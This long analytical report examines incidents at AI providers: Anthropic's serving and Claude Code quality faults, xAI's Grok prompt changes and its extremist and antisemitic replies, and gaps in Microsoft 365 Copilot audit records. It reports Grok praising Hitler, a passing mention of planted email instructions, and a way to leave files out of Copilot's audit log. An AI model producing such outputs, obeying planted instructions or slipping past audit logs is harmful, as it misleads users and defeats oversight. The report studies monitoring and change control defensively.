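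The study covered ten providers but not Anthropic, and only 23% of the services it could reach on one large gateway supplied probabilities. Its method also cannot distinguish a change to the model from a change to the serving layer. The method would have been unlikely to catch the routing error in the early weeks, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted. At that rate, one request an hour for a day would have an 82% chance of producing no misrouted requests.

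Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a method that doesn't need probabilities. It uses prompts that produce a near-tie between two tokens, because near-ties are sensitive to small differences. A user sends each prompt several times at the lowest temperature, keeps the prompts that produce more than one answer, and later checks whether the mix of answers has changed. The researchers found suitable prompts for most of the 131 services they tested. The sampling problem remains, because a test request has to reach a faulty server to reveal the fault.

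### Why detection took weeks

The routing error began on 5 August, and the fix began 30 days later, on 4 September. Anthropic received complaints from early August but could not at first tell them from the usual variation in feedback. Its caution was understandable, because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison (2025) observes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

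Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, spot-checked answers and deployed to a small group. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would also barely change a benchmark score. If Claude normally scores 70% on a test with one request per task, its score would drop to about 69.4% even if every misrouted request failed.

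Random variation is larger than that. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on one benchmark. Scores from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and their standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero. With that much noise, engineers would need nearly 60 full runs before the fault and as many after it to see a drop of 0.6 points clearly. The test machines add more noise. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a 6-point gap between the best- and worst-resourced set-ups on a coding benchmark.

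A 16% share should have been easier to notice, but only in a test sent through the same router as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems to catch such errors, which suggests it was not doing so in August.

The overlap made the faults harder to diagnose. They affected different models on different dates and produced different symptoms, so no single cause was apparent from the reports. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase to that day's load-balancing change. That afternoon, it announced that it had found the fault in Opus 4.1, which may have seemed enough to explain the complaints.

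Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the log of its public notices, shows that the extent of the faults became clear only gradually. On 9 September, Anthropic announced that it had resolved two faults, the routing error and another that affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault.

Anthropic's privacy controls also slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not look through the bad answers for a pattern. Every provider faces this conflict between privacy and logging.

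### Records that link complaints to changes

Anthropic admits that it had no clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes. Much of this can be done without reading conversations. Suppose 100,000 requests arrive in a day, and users complain about one in 1,000 normal answers but about ten in 1,000 answers from the wrong servers.

| Server group | Short requests | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 |
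|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,200 | 99 | 1 |
| Long-context | 800 | 8 | 10 |
| All | 100,000 | 107 | 1.07 |

Without the fault, there would be about 100 complaints. An increase of seven could easily be chance, so the total would not alarm anyone. But complaints about responses from the long-context servers would rise from about one to eight. An engineer can see this if each complaint includes the request's identifier and the record under that identifier names the server group.

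OpenAI built a link of this kind a month later, after complaints about Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a new feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. They examined more than 100 reports a day and also tested each type of hardware separately. They found no single large fault, but they did find slightly worse results on some older hardware, which OpenAI removed, and a token selection bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence. OpenAI estimated that the bug had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

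Each of the Claude faults would have required a different comparison:

| Fault | What to record for each request | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Prompt length, server group, version of the routing rules | Short prompts on long-context servers |
| Stray characters | Scripts used in the prompt and the answer, software version, model | A rise in unexpected scripts after a release |
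| Compiler bug | Version of the sampling code, chip type, batch size, whether the likeliest token stayed on the list | Missing top tokens at particular batch sizes |

Software can fill in all these fields without showing anyone the conversation. Anthropic may have had the data for the first row at the time. It later calculated shares of misrouted requests as small as 0.0004%, so it presumably had routing records that nobody had compared with prompt lengths.

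For the last field in the table, a check inside the sampling code might have made the compiler bug disappear, because the bug changed when debugging tools were on. Replaying recorded answers on a trusted system avoids this problem. Karvonen and colleagues tested replay on a simulated bug that, for 1% of tokens, made the software pick from the model's top 2 or top 32 tokens with equal probability. They detected both versions with a small Llama model. With a larger Qwen model on mixed hardware, a simple average missed the top-2 version, and they found it only by giving more weight to rare, large deviations.

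### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic corrected the routing rules, but was still rolling out the fix on Bedrock when it published the postmortem. It replaced approximate top-k with the exact operation, which now carried much less of a performance penalty, and moved some more calculations to 32-bit precision. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and began working with the compiler's engineers on a fix.

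To find future faults sooner, the company developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, but it has not published how they work. Gu and colleagues use a ratio for a similar purpose. They run a model in a trusted program at 16 and 32 bits and measure the difference between the two results at each stage of the calculation. They then divide the suspect program's difference from the 32-bit result by the trusted program's difference. If rounding moves the trusted result by 0.02 and the suspect result is off by 0.021, the ratio is about 1, and rounding is enough to explain the error. If the suspect result is off by 0.4, the ratio is 20, and there is probably a bug at or before that stage. Their software identified the right component on the first attempt in 80% of test cases, at a cost of about $30 per case. It examines the model's code and low-level routines,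 so it would not catch a router that picks the wrong server.

The continuous tests on production systems are better suited to detecting routing errors, but sticky routing affects them too. If 500 test messages share one session, they may all go to the same server. With a new session for each message and a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about four should be misrouted.

Anthropic also promised tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep reporting bad answers. It still needed those reports in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that three changes to the Claude Code product, outside the serving layer, made answers worse that year, and that the company's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems.

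## Three product changes that degraded Claude Code, March to April 2026

In March and April 2026, users again complained for weeks that Claude had gotten worse, this time mainly at programming. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April traces the decline to three changes in the application layer of Claude Code. According to Anthropic, the changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API or the serving layer.

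| Change | Start | End, according to Anthropic | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn instead of once | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The claim that the models themselves stayed the same rests partly on trust in Anthropic, but the repairs support it because they changed a setting, some program code and a line of the prompt. Users could also undo the lower effort setting themselves.

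### A lower default for reasoning effort

The effort setting influences how much reasoning Claude writes before it answers or acts. More reasoning usually improves the result, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. Claude Code sends the effort level to the API with each request.

Anthropic set the default effort level to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February. Some users then waited so long for answers that Claude Code seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog box.

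In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, defended the decision as the best balance of quality, speed and cost for most users. One user replied that they had noticed the new default only when output quality "nosedived", and that they lost about a day's work as a result. Anthropic added start-up notices and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium.

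The postmortem's end date of 7 April is wrong for many customers. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that high effort returned that day for Team and Enterprise customers, and for people using Claude Code with an API key or through a cloud platform. Individual Pro and Max subscribers using Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 got it back only in the week of 20 to 24 April, according to an Anthropic weekly summary. By the postmortem's dates, no fault was active between 10 and 16 April, but these subscribers still had a known reason to complain.

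### What Claude could see after a break

Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new message, so the reasons for its previous edits stay in context. It also relies on the API's cached results for earlier text, which expire after a period of inactivity. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Cherny, in which a user returns to a 900,000-token session after an hour's break. The next message would make the API process all 900,000 tokens again and use up a large part of the user's allowance.

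Anthropic's solution was to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code also had the API clear it on every later turn.

Suppose a programmer at the ferry company works on the fare calculator, takes a 90-minute lunch and returns to the same session. The table follows the current rule in Anthropic's *Context editing*, where a request to keep one turn of reasoning keeps only the turn in progress.

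| Turn after lunch | Programmer's message | Claude's reasoning during the turn | Earlier reasoning in view without the bug | Earlier reasoning in view with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Round child fares to 10 cents | Refunds use the stored fare, so round only the displayed price | None | None |
| 2 | Do the same for group fares | Group discounts come last, so round after the discount | Turn 1 | None |
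| 3 | Write tests for both | The test data has no groups, so add one | Turns 1 and 2 | None |
| 4 | Tidy up the duplicated code | Decide where the rounding belongs | Turns 1, 2 and 3 | None |

On turn 4, Claude can still see the programmer's messages, the files and its own edits. With the bug, it can't see why it kept the rounding out of the stored fare, unless it gave the reason in its visible reply. It may therefore move the rounding into the stored fare and break the refunds, or reread the refund code to work out the reason again. Users reported this sort of forgetfulness and repetition, along with odd tool choices.

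The postmortem describes the rule slightly differently, with the API keeping the most recent block of reasoning. Turn 4 would then include the reasoning from turn 3, but the decision about refunds would still be lost. The postmortem doesn't make clear whether reasoning from before lunch was supposed to return after turn 1, so the table omits it.

Interrupting Claude made the problem worse. If the programmer sent "use the existing test file" while Claude was running a tool on turn 3, the message started a new turn, and Claude lost the reasoning for its current task.

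The bug probably also explains why users reached their limits sooner. The API can reuse cached work only up to the first point where the new prompt differs from the old one. If Claude reasons briefly on turn 2 and then reads 40,000 tokens of files, the bug removes that reasoning on turn 3, and the API has to process the 40,000 tokens again. At the prices of a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic (2026) lists at $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million from the cache, those tokens would cost 32 cents instead of 0.8 cents. Anthropic believes the bug caused the reports of quotas running out quickly, and it reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April.

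### Why reviews, tests and staff missed the bug

The faulty code got past several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A test that starts a new session, completes a task and stops would never trigger it.

Anthropic calls this a corner case, but some people work this way most of the time. Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in recently started ones.

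Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The company later gave the faulty code to its automated review tool. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. The test covered only one bug, and the reviewers knew there was one to find, but the result suggests that reviewers need to see both sides of an interface, since the bug lay where Claude Code's handling of history met the API's.

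A more direct test would be to set the clock forward an hour, send three messages and count how often the API cleared reasoning. The API's response now includes the number of turns and tokens cleared, so a program could do the counting.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. Before its release on 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline.

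During the investigation, engineers used a method called ablation, in which they removed individual lines from the prompt and tested the model again. The effect of a line is

score with the full prompt − score without that line

A negative result means the line does harm. Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations this time, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the line in its 20 April release.

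The earlier tests had probably measured the wrong things, so repeating them would not have helped. A drop of 3 points is five times as large as the one that misrouting could have caused in August 2025, so distinguishing it from noise takes about a twenty-fifth as many runs, or two to three on each side instead of nearly 60. Anthropic does not say whether it means 3 points or 3% of the score, or how many runs it made.

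Ablation can also raise false alarms. If engineers test 40 harmless lines and each has a 5% chance of looking harmful by luck, they should expect to blame about two of them. Luck is a less likely explanation here because both models showed the drop.

Overlapping lines can cause the opposite mistake. If two lines are both instructions to be brief, removing either one may change nothing because the other still applies. Anthropic blames the length limit "in combination with other prompt changes", so engineers would ideally test some lines in pairs.

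InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the repair, and got better results with a script that counteracted them. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one user's impression is weak evidence, and the remaining instructions may not have included the length limit. A public history of the prompt would show whether they did.

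Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue testing individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and it has told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the intended model. That rule could have prevented a limit written for Opus 4.7 from also applying to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic will also give any change that might reduce quality a longer trial period and a gradual release, and more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.

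These are sensible controls, and review before release also makes it harder to make unauthorised edits like those to xAI's Grok in 2025. But they are internal. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked for users to be notified each time the prompt changes, and the postmortem contains no promise to do so.

### Whether a disliked setting is an error

The history bug made Claude Code do something its developers had not intended. The length limit shortened Claude's text as intended, but it also made the code worse, which Anthropic had not expected. The lower effort setting worked as designed, and Anthropic knew it would reduce quality somewhat.

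The effort setting arguably should not be called erroneous behaviour, because Anthropic announced it, users could reverse it, and faster answers are a reasonable goal. Users' dislike alone does not make a change an error, since by that standard price rises would be errors too.

But a user who missed the dialog got a worse answer to the same request as before. To them, the change looked exactly like a silent fault. A company that had tested Claude Code at high effort before adopting it could then have been using a configuration it had never tested.

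The change was probably a poor product decision, and Anthropic calls it "the wrong tradeoff". An auditor should still be able to see it as a dated configuration change. Users need clear notice of such a change and an easy way to reverse it, rather than the repair that a bug would need.

### Weeks without a full explanation

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered the complaints for Fortune nine days before the postmortem appeared. Nolan's follow-up, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026), reported that some users felt "gaslit" because Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, called the month-long wait "crummy".

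LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) counts about seven weeks from the first change to the postmortem. Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive LeadDev interviewed, wanted companies to acknowledge an investigation even before they know the cause. This seems fair, since Anthropic had begun looking into the reports in early March.

LeadDev overstates its criticism that Anthropic silently degraded Claude Code for seven weeks, because the company had announced the effort change. The criticism fits the other two changes better. The release notes of 10 April list dozens of fixes but do not name the history bug, and those of 16 April do not mention the length limit.

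Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. The company told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it denies degrading its models on purpose. The suspicion is reasonable for the change that lowered effort, because lower effort saves computing power. The history bug is evidence against a general plan to save computing power, because it made the API repeat work.

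### What users' logs could and could not show

Some users investigated for themselves, including Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* reports that on 2 April she posted an analysis of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, which concluded that Claude's reasoning had become much shallower since February. According to LeadDev, she also found that Claude had begun to edit files before reading enough of them.

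Cherny replied that Claude Code had stopped displaying reasoning in February, and that the files on users' computers no longer contained it. A gap in the files could mean either that Claude had not reasoned or that the program had not stored the reasoning. The finding about edits is stronger because tool calls do not depend on what the program displays. But Anthropic's three changes cannot fully explain a decline that began in February, because the earliest of them dates from March.

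Anthropic's records contained information that users' files did not. When another user supplied the identifiers of five conversations, Cherny checked them and found that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the new default as the cause. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, a feature with which the model adjusts how long it reasons, and suggested switching it off. One user reported a huge improvement and another reported none. The postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among the causes.

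### Values to record for each request

Customers can now see some of this themselves. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains how a company can export a record of each Claude Code request, including the model, effort level, request identifier and tokens read from or written to the cache. Anthropic added the effort level to these records only after the last of the three changes had ended, according to the release notes copied in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*.

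| Change | Values to record | Sign of the change | In Claude Code's standard request record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower effort | Effort level, and whether the user or the default set it | High becomes medium without any action by the user | Level only |
| Cleared reasoning | Time since the last request, turns and tokens cleared, cache use | Clearing on every turn after a break, with more tokens reprocessed | Cache use only |
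| Length limit | Version of the system prompt and of Claude Code | A new prompt version on 16 April | No prompt version |

A company can also log whole requests, including the system prompt, though Claude Code removes earlier reasoning from these logs. Another option exports the complete system prompt whenever it changes, but it requires a tracing mode that Anthropic recommends only for debugging. Companies need Anthropic's approval to use that mode in interactive sessions.

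A version number or hash would be much lighter, but it should cover only the fixed part of the prompt. Some other parts differ between users, so a hash of the whole prompt would change even if Anthropic had edited nothing.

The record should also list any experiments that apply to the session. Anthropic's engineers could then have compared sessions with and without the display change, and might have noticed sooner that it was hiding the history bug. Every entry should name the model too, because Claude Code passes some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model. InfoQ quotes a user who warned that in automated work, a resulting drop in quality may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

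Individual subscribers have fewer tools. Since August 2026, the /cost command has shown how often a session missed the cache, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates* (2026). Repeated cache misses after a lunch break would have been a useful clue in April.

For its newest models, the API also checks that reasoning comes back with the same prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If they differ, the API returns an error or, if the developer prefers, drops the reasoning and lists what it dropped. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* presents this check as a defence against companies that copy Claude's abilities, but the check also exposes some faults in conversation history that would otherwise go unnoticed. It would not have caught the April bug, because Claude Code had used the API's own clearing function, which the check permits.

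## Changes to Grok's instructions, May and July 2025

The length limit that made Claude Code worse had gone through weeks of testing. Eleven months earlier, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without the review xAI required. Grok also runs as a bot on X, the social network xAI owns, and replies to posts that tag @grok.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One user who asked about baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got an explanation of those claims, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

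VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement xAI then issued. xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes and made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person, publish the text of the edit or explain how the edit got past review.

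A reply Grok generated for a user attributed the change to "some rogue employee". Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* attributes that phrase to the company, but it does not appear in xAI's statement. Grok's reply is weak evidence, because a model normally has no access to records of who edited its prompt and may repeat what people are posting.

A similar incident had occurred in February, when users found a line in Grok's prompt instructing it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). eWeek reports that code reviewers also missed the change, which would mean xAI already had a review step. Babuschkin argued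 that the system was working as it should because users could read the prompt and xAI removed the line once they complained, but users could object only after the line had gone live.

### Sixteen hours in July

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that handles requests before Grok's model receives them. The update unexpectedly added old instructions, which xAI had meant to stop using, to the bot's prompt. By the next day Grok was praising Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and echoing extremist posts. xAI noticed the replies that morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces xAI's full account.

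Engineers then ran ablation tests on the prompt, as Anthropic later did with Claude Code. They blamed three instructions: to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep it engaging. A bot that matches the tone of an abusive thread becomes abusive, and its replies may then add to the abuse it responds to next.

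At least three hours passed between the morning and the shutdown, even though xAI had promised a monitoring team in May. xAI would probably have been faster if it had restored the previous evening's code first and then looked for the responsible lines.

### Change control for a prompt

A one-sentence change to a system prompt can affect every answer within minutes. *Promptware Engineering* (2025), which applies software engineering methods to prompts, recommends keeping version histories, automatically comparing old and new text, and restricting who can edit.

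Suppose the ferry company wants to replace version 31 of its booking assistant's prompt. Any engineer may propose a version 32, but only a release program can put it into use, and only after a second person reviews test results and approves it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of test cases whenever the prompt template changes. The tests check for broken rules, such as a weakened refusal, rather than harmless differences in wording.

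*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using a new prompt for 5–10% of traffic at first, watching the results for 24 to 48 hours, and returning to the old prompt immediately if they get worse.

Approval is not much use if the live prompt can differ from the approved one. The ferry company's software therefore hashes the fixed part of the prompt just before it reaches the model and compares the result with the approved hash. If they differ, it raises an alert. The records might look like this, with invented hashes:

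| Time | Event | Live hash |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:05 | Engineer proposes version 32 and gives a reason | 7d2e |
| Monday 15:40 | Head of bookings approves version 32 after tests | 7d2e |
| Monday 16:00 | Release program gives version 32 to 5% of conversations | 7d2e and a95b |
| Tuesday 09:00 | Software finds a prompt that matches neither approved version | c418 |
| Tuesday 09:01 | Engineer restores version 31 everywhere and lists 63 affected replies | 7d2e |

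The rollback adds a new entry without erasing anything, so an investigator can still see what went wrong and for how long. To list the affected replies, the company needs logs that link each output to the exact prompt version used. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) also calls for such logs. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a business system that records a cryptographic identifier, the approval and the deployment time for each prompt version, but warns that such records do not prove that anyone validated each change.

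### What would have caught each change

In May, xAI needed to make it technically impossible for one employee to change the live prompt alone. A stricter review rule would not have been enough, because the person who made the edit had bypassed review. Comparing the live prompt's hash with the approved hash could also have raised an alert at the first request after the edit, as long as the same person could not replace the approved hash.

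The July update was a different problem because xAI describes it as an ordinary software update, so the person who released it may well have had permission. A reviewer could have approved the code without seeing the old sentences it would bring back. The proposed test framework might have missed the problem too, since it runs when the model, prompt templates, search ranking or source documents change, but not when other upstream code does. It would be safer to run the tests whenever the assembled prompt changes for any reason.

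The hash check also has to cover the text that reaches the model. A hash of that text would have changed on the night of 7 July. If xAI had hashed only the template file, the hash would have matched throughout those 16 hours, because code that ran later added the extra instructions.

xAI says that it tests the bot end to end before releases, including against the range of personas on X. It has not explained why those tests missed the July fault. They may have used a prompt without the added instructions, or threads that were too polite. After the incident, it tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had triggered the bad replies.

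A staged release would have reduced the harm, since sixteen hours at 5% of traffic is equivalent to 48 minutes at full traffic. It would also have made rare faults harder to see. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a letter from members of Congress published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, notes that Grok repeated one antisemitic trope over 100 times in an hour. At 5% of traffic, Grok might have repeated it only about five times, so staff would have needed software that looks for such phrases.

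### Publishing the prompts

xAI's GitHub repository gave outsiders a dated history of the published text. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) used it to trace several edits in one week of July 2025, including a new instruction to "never parrot the crap from context". Willison (2025) used it to find xAI's response to another fault, in which Grok 4 answered a question about its surname by searching the web and picking up the "MechaHitler" meme.

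The history also showed an instruction that was suspected early on of causing the July outburst. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI removed the instruction on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI later blamed other lines, and its new prompts included a revised version of the instruction that required "empirical evidence". Outsiders could see these edits but could not tell whether xAI had removed the line as a precaution or because tests had implicated it.

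The most important text, the line about offending people who are politically correct, appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts, as Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. He called xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and wanted the repository to update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would help with delays and forgotten updates. But the files are templates that software fills in when a request arrives, so publishing them automatically would still have missed instructions that other code added.

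Anthropic's prompts also show this gap. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared five prompts that the company had published with leaked versions, which were five to eight times as long and contained far more instructions about tools. Leaked prompts can be inaccurate, but the difference is too large to ignore.

Outsiders can sometimes also detect hidden text from token counts. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the number of input tokens a service reports with the number the auditor sent. If an auditor sends 200 tokens and the service repeatedly reports 340, something has added 140. The test reveals only the length of the hidden text, and it wouldn't work on X, where the bot's replies come without token counts.

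Changes in a model's behaviour can also suggest that its instructions have changed. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far Grok 4 endorsed an ethnonationalist, pseudo-scientific claim. On Grok's website, the average score rose from 33.2 in October 2025 to 71.0 two weeks later, while through the API it stayed at 24.8. The researchers found no official documentation of a change, though Musk shared a post about an update to Grok's prompts on 7 November. A change to the website's prompt is the most likely explanation, but xAI could also have switched the website to a different version of the model.

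A provider could do better by publishing the fixed part of its prompt and attaching a signed hash of that text to every reply. Users could then check that the two match. They would still have to trust the provider to hash the text it really used, unless an independent auditor could inspect the servers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), requires signatories to include the system prompt in a report on the model. An authority would also need logs to know which prompt was running on a particular day.

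xAI has not kept up its own remedy. On xAI's GitHub page in September 2026, the prompt repository showed no update since 18 November 2025, although the company had updated three other repositories that same month. After several edits in a single week of July 2025, it is very unlikely that Grok's prompts then stayed the same for almost ten months. Willison (2026) was by April describing Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. xAI's public history therefore covers about six months, and anyone who reads it today should not assume that it describes the current Grok.

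### Code or model

xAI's July statement called the fault "independent of the underlying language model". In an August letter to lawmakers, quoted by Jewish Insider, its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called it "a bug, plain and simple". Lim wrote that xAI had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and that other services using the same model were unaffected.

If those facts are right, they are strong evidence that the update triggered the outburst, because the weights stayed the same, the behaviour changed after the update, and the fault appeared only where the added instructions were used. xAI also says it confirmed the fix with further tests, but it has published no results.

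However, none of the three instructions mentions Hitler or Jews. A differently trained model might have followed them by being blunt or sarcastic while still refusing to praise Hitler. Musk explained that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", a weakness that training could have reduced. In a letter that Congressman Gottheimer's office published in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), House members also asked why an observer should not conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training data and weights.

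In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, thought a change in training was more likely than a prompt to explain the outburst. But he was discussing the published line about politically incorrect claims, before xAI disclosed the deprecated instructions, so his doubts count for less against the final explanation. His other point, that a separate hate speech detector could have blocked the posts whatever the prompt contained, still holds. xAI's first statement said that it had since acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which suggests that any earlier filter was inadequate.

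A fair test would give the same 1,000 threads to Grok and to another model, with and without the deprecated instructions. The results might look like this, with invented numbers of extremist replies:

| Model | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 1 | 60 |
| Another model | 1 | 3 |

xAI's tests compared the two columns for Grok. Here the instructions add 59 extremist replies from Grok but only two from the other model, so most of the harm depends on the combination of prompt and weights. If the other model also produced 60, xAI's case would be much stronger. xAI is probably right that nobody changed the model, but that does not make the model's training irrelevant to how badly it behaved.

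### Doubts about repeated explanations

By late July, xAI had offered a technical or procedural explanation three times in five months. The members of Congress who wrote on 21 July objected that xAI had already dismissed earlier antisemitic comments as the result of unauthorised modifications, and asked which of the checks promised in May it had introduced. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the July explanation a "flimsy excuse", citing Musk's stated wish to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts".

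The repetition suggests that xAI's controls were poor, but it does not make the explanations false. Musk's political aims do not show who or what added a particular line. Outsiders can check some of the three accounts better than others. In February users had seen the instruction themselves, and in July xAI published the instructions it blamed, with times.

The May account is the weakest because the statement left out the wording of the edit. xAI later blamed the same edit for Grok's questioning of whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. An instruction about South Africa would not obviously affect an answer about the Holocaust. Without the exact text, outsiders cannot tell whether the edit was broader than it seemed or the answer had another cause.

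## Missing audit entries and ignored confidentiality labels in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails, chats and documents, and Microsoft automatically writes an audit record of each exchange. This gives companies a log of their own, whereas people who used Grok on X had none to check xAI's account against. In 2025 some of Copilot's audit records turned out to be incomplete. In early 2026 Copilot summarised confidential emails that customers had set a policy to exclude.

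### What a Copilot audit record contains

According to Microsoft's documentation, a record identifies the user, the time and the application in which the exchange took place. It also lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed to produce its answer. Suppose a manager at the ferry company asks Copilot to summarise the plan for the winter timetable. In simplified form, the record might look like this:

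| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| User | manager-08 |
| Time and place | 6 May, 10:14, Copilot in Teams |
| Prompt and response | Two message identifiers, no text |
| Resource | "Winter plan.docx" and its address in the company's file store |
| Action and status | Read, success |
| Sensitivity label | Internal |
| Policy details | Empty, because no rule blocked or restricted the file |
| Model | Name, version and publisher |

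The audit record usefully includes the model version. Other fields flag suspected attacks, including resources that seem to contain planted instructions, like the email in EchoLeak.

The audit record does not include the text of the conversation. Microsoft leaves it out deliberately, for privacy and security, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. Microsoft stores the text separately, in compliance records that authorised staff can search. This resembles the compromise suggested earlier, which keeps metadata in the audit trail and the full text under stricter access.

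A security analyst can therefore see, without reading the manager's question, that Copilot read the winter plan for manager-08. But the analyst depends heavily on the list of resources. If the file's name is missing from that list, the record looks the same as one for a harmless question about spelling.

### Files missing from the record

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a company that sells security training, found that the audit record sometimes omitted a file that Copilot had used. He discovered this by accident while testing a Pistachio feature that relied on these records. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, his account of the case, explains that the omission could happen by chance, but a user could also cause it on purpose.

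An employee about to join a competitor could therefore have had Copilot summarise company documents without leaving the usual evidence. The employee would still have needed permission to open those documents, because Copilot works with the permissions of the person who asks. That requirement does little to help an investigator, since people who misuse files often have permission to read them.

The ordinary file log probably did not record the accesses missing from the Copilot record either. When Copilot reads a file, the access appears in the Copilot record and not as a normal file access by the user. Korman considers this correct, since the user did not open the file directly, but it means that the two logs could not be used to check each other.

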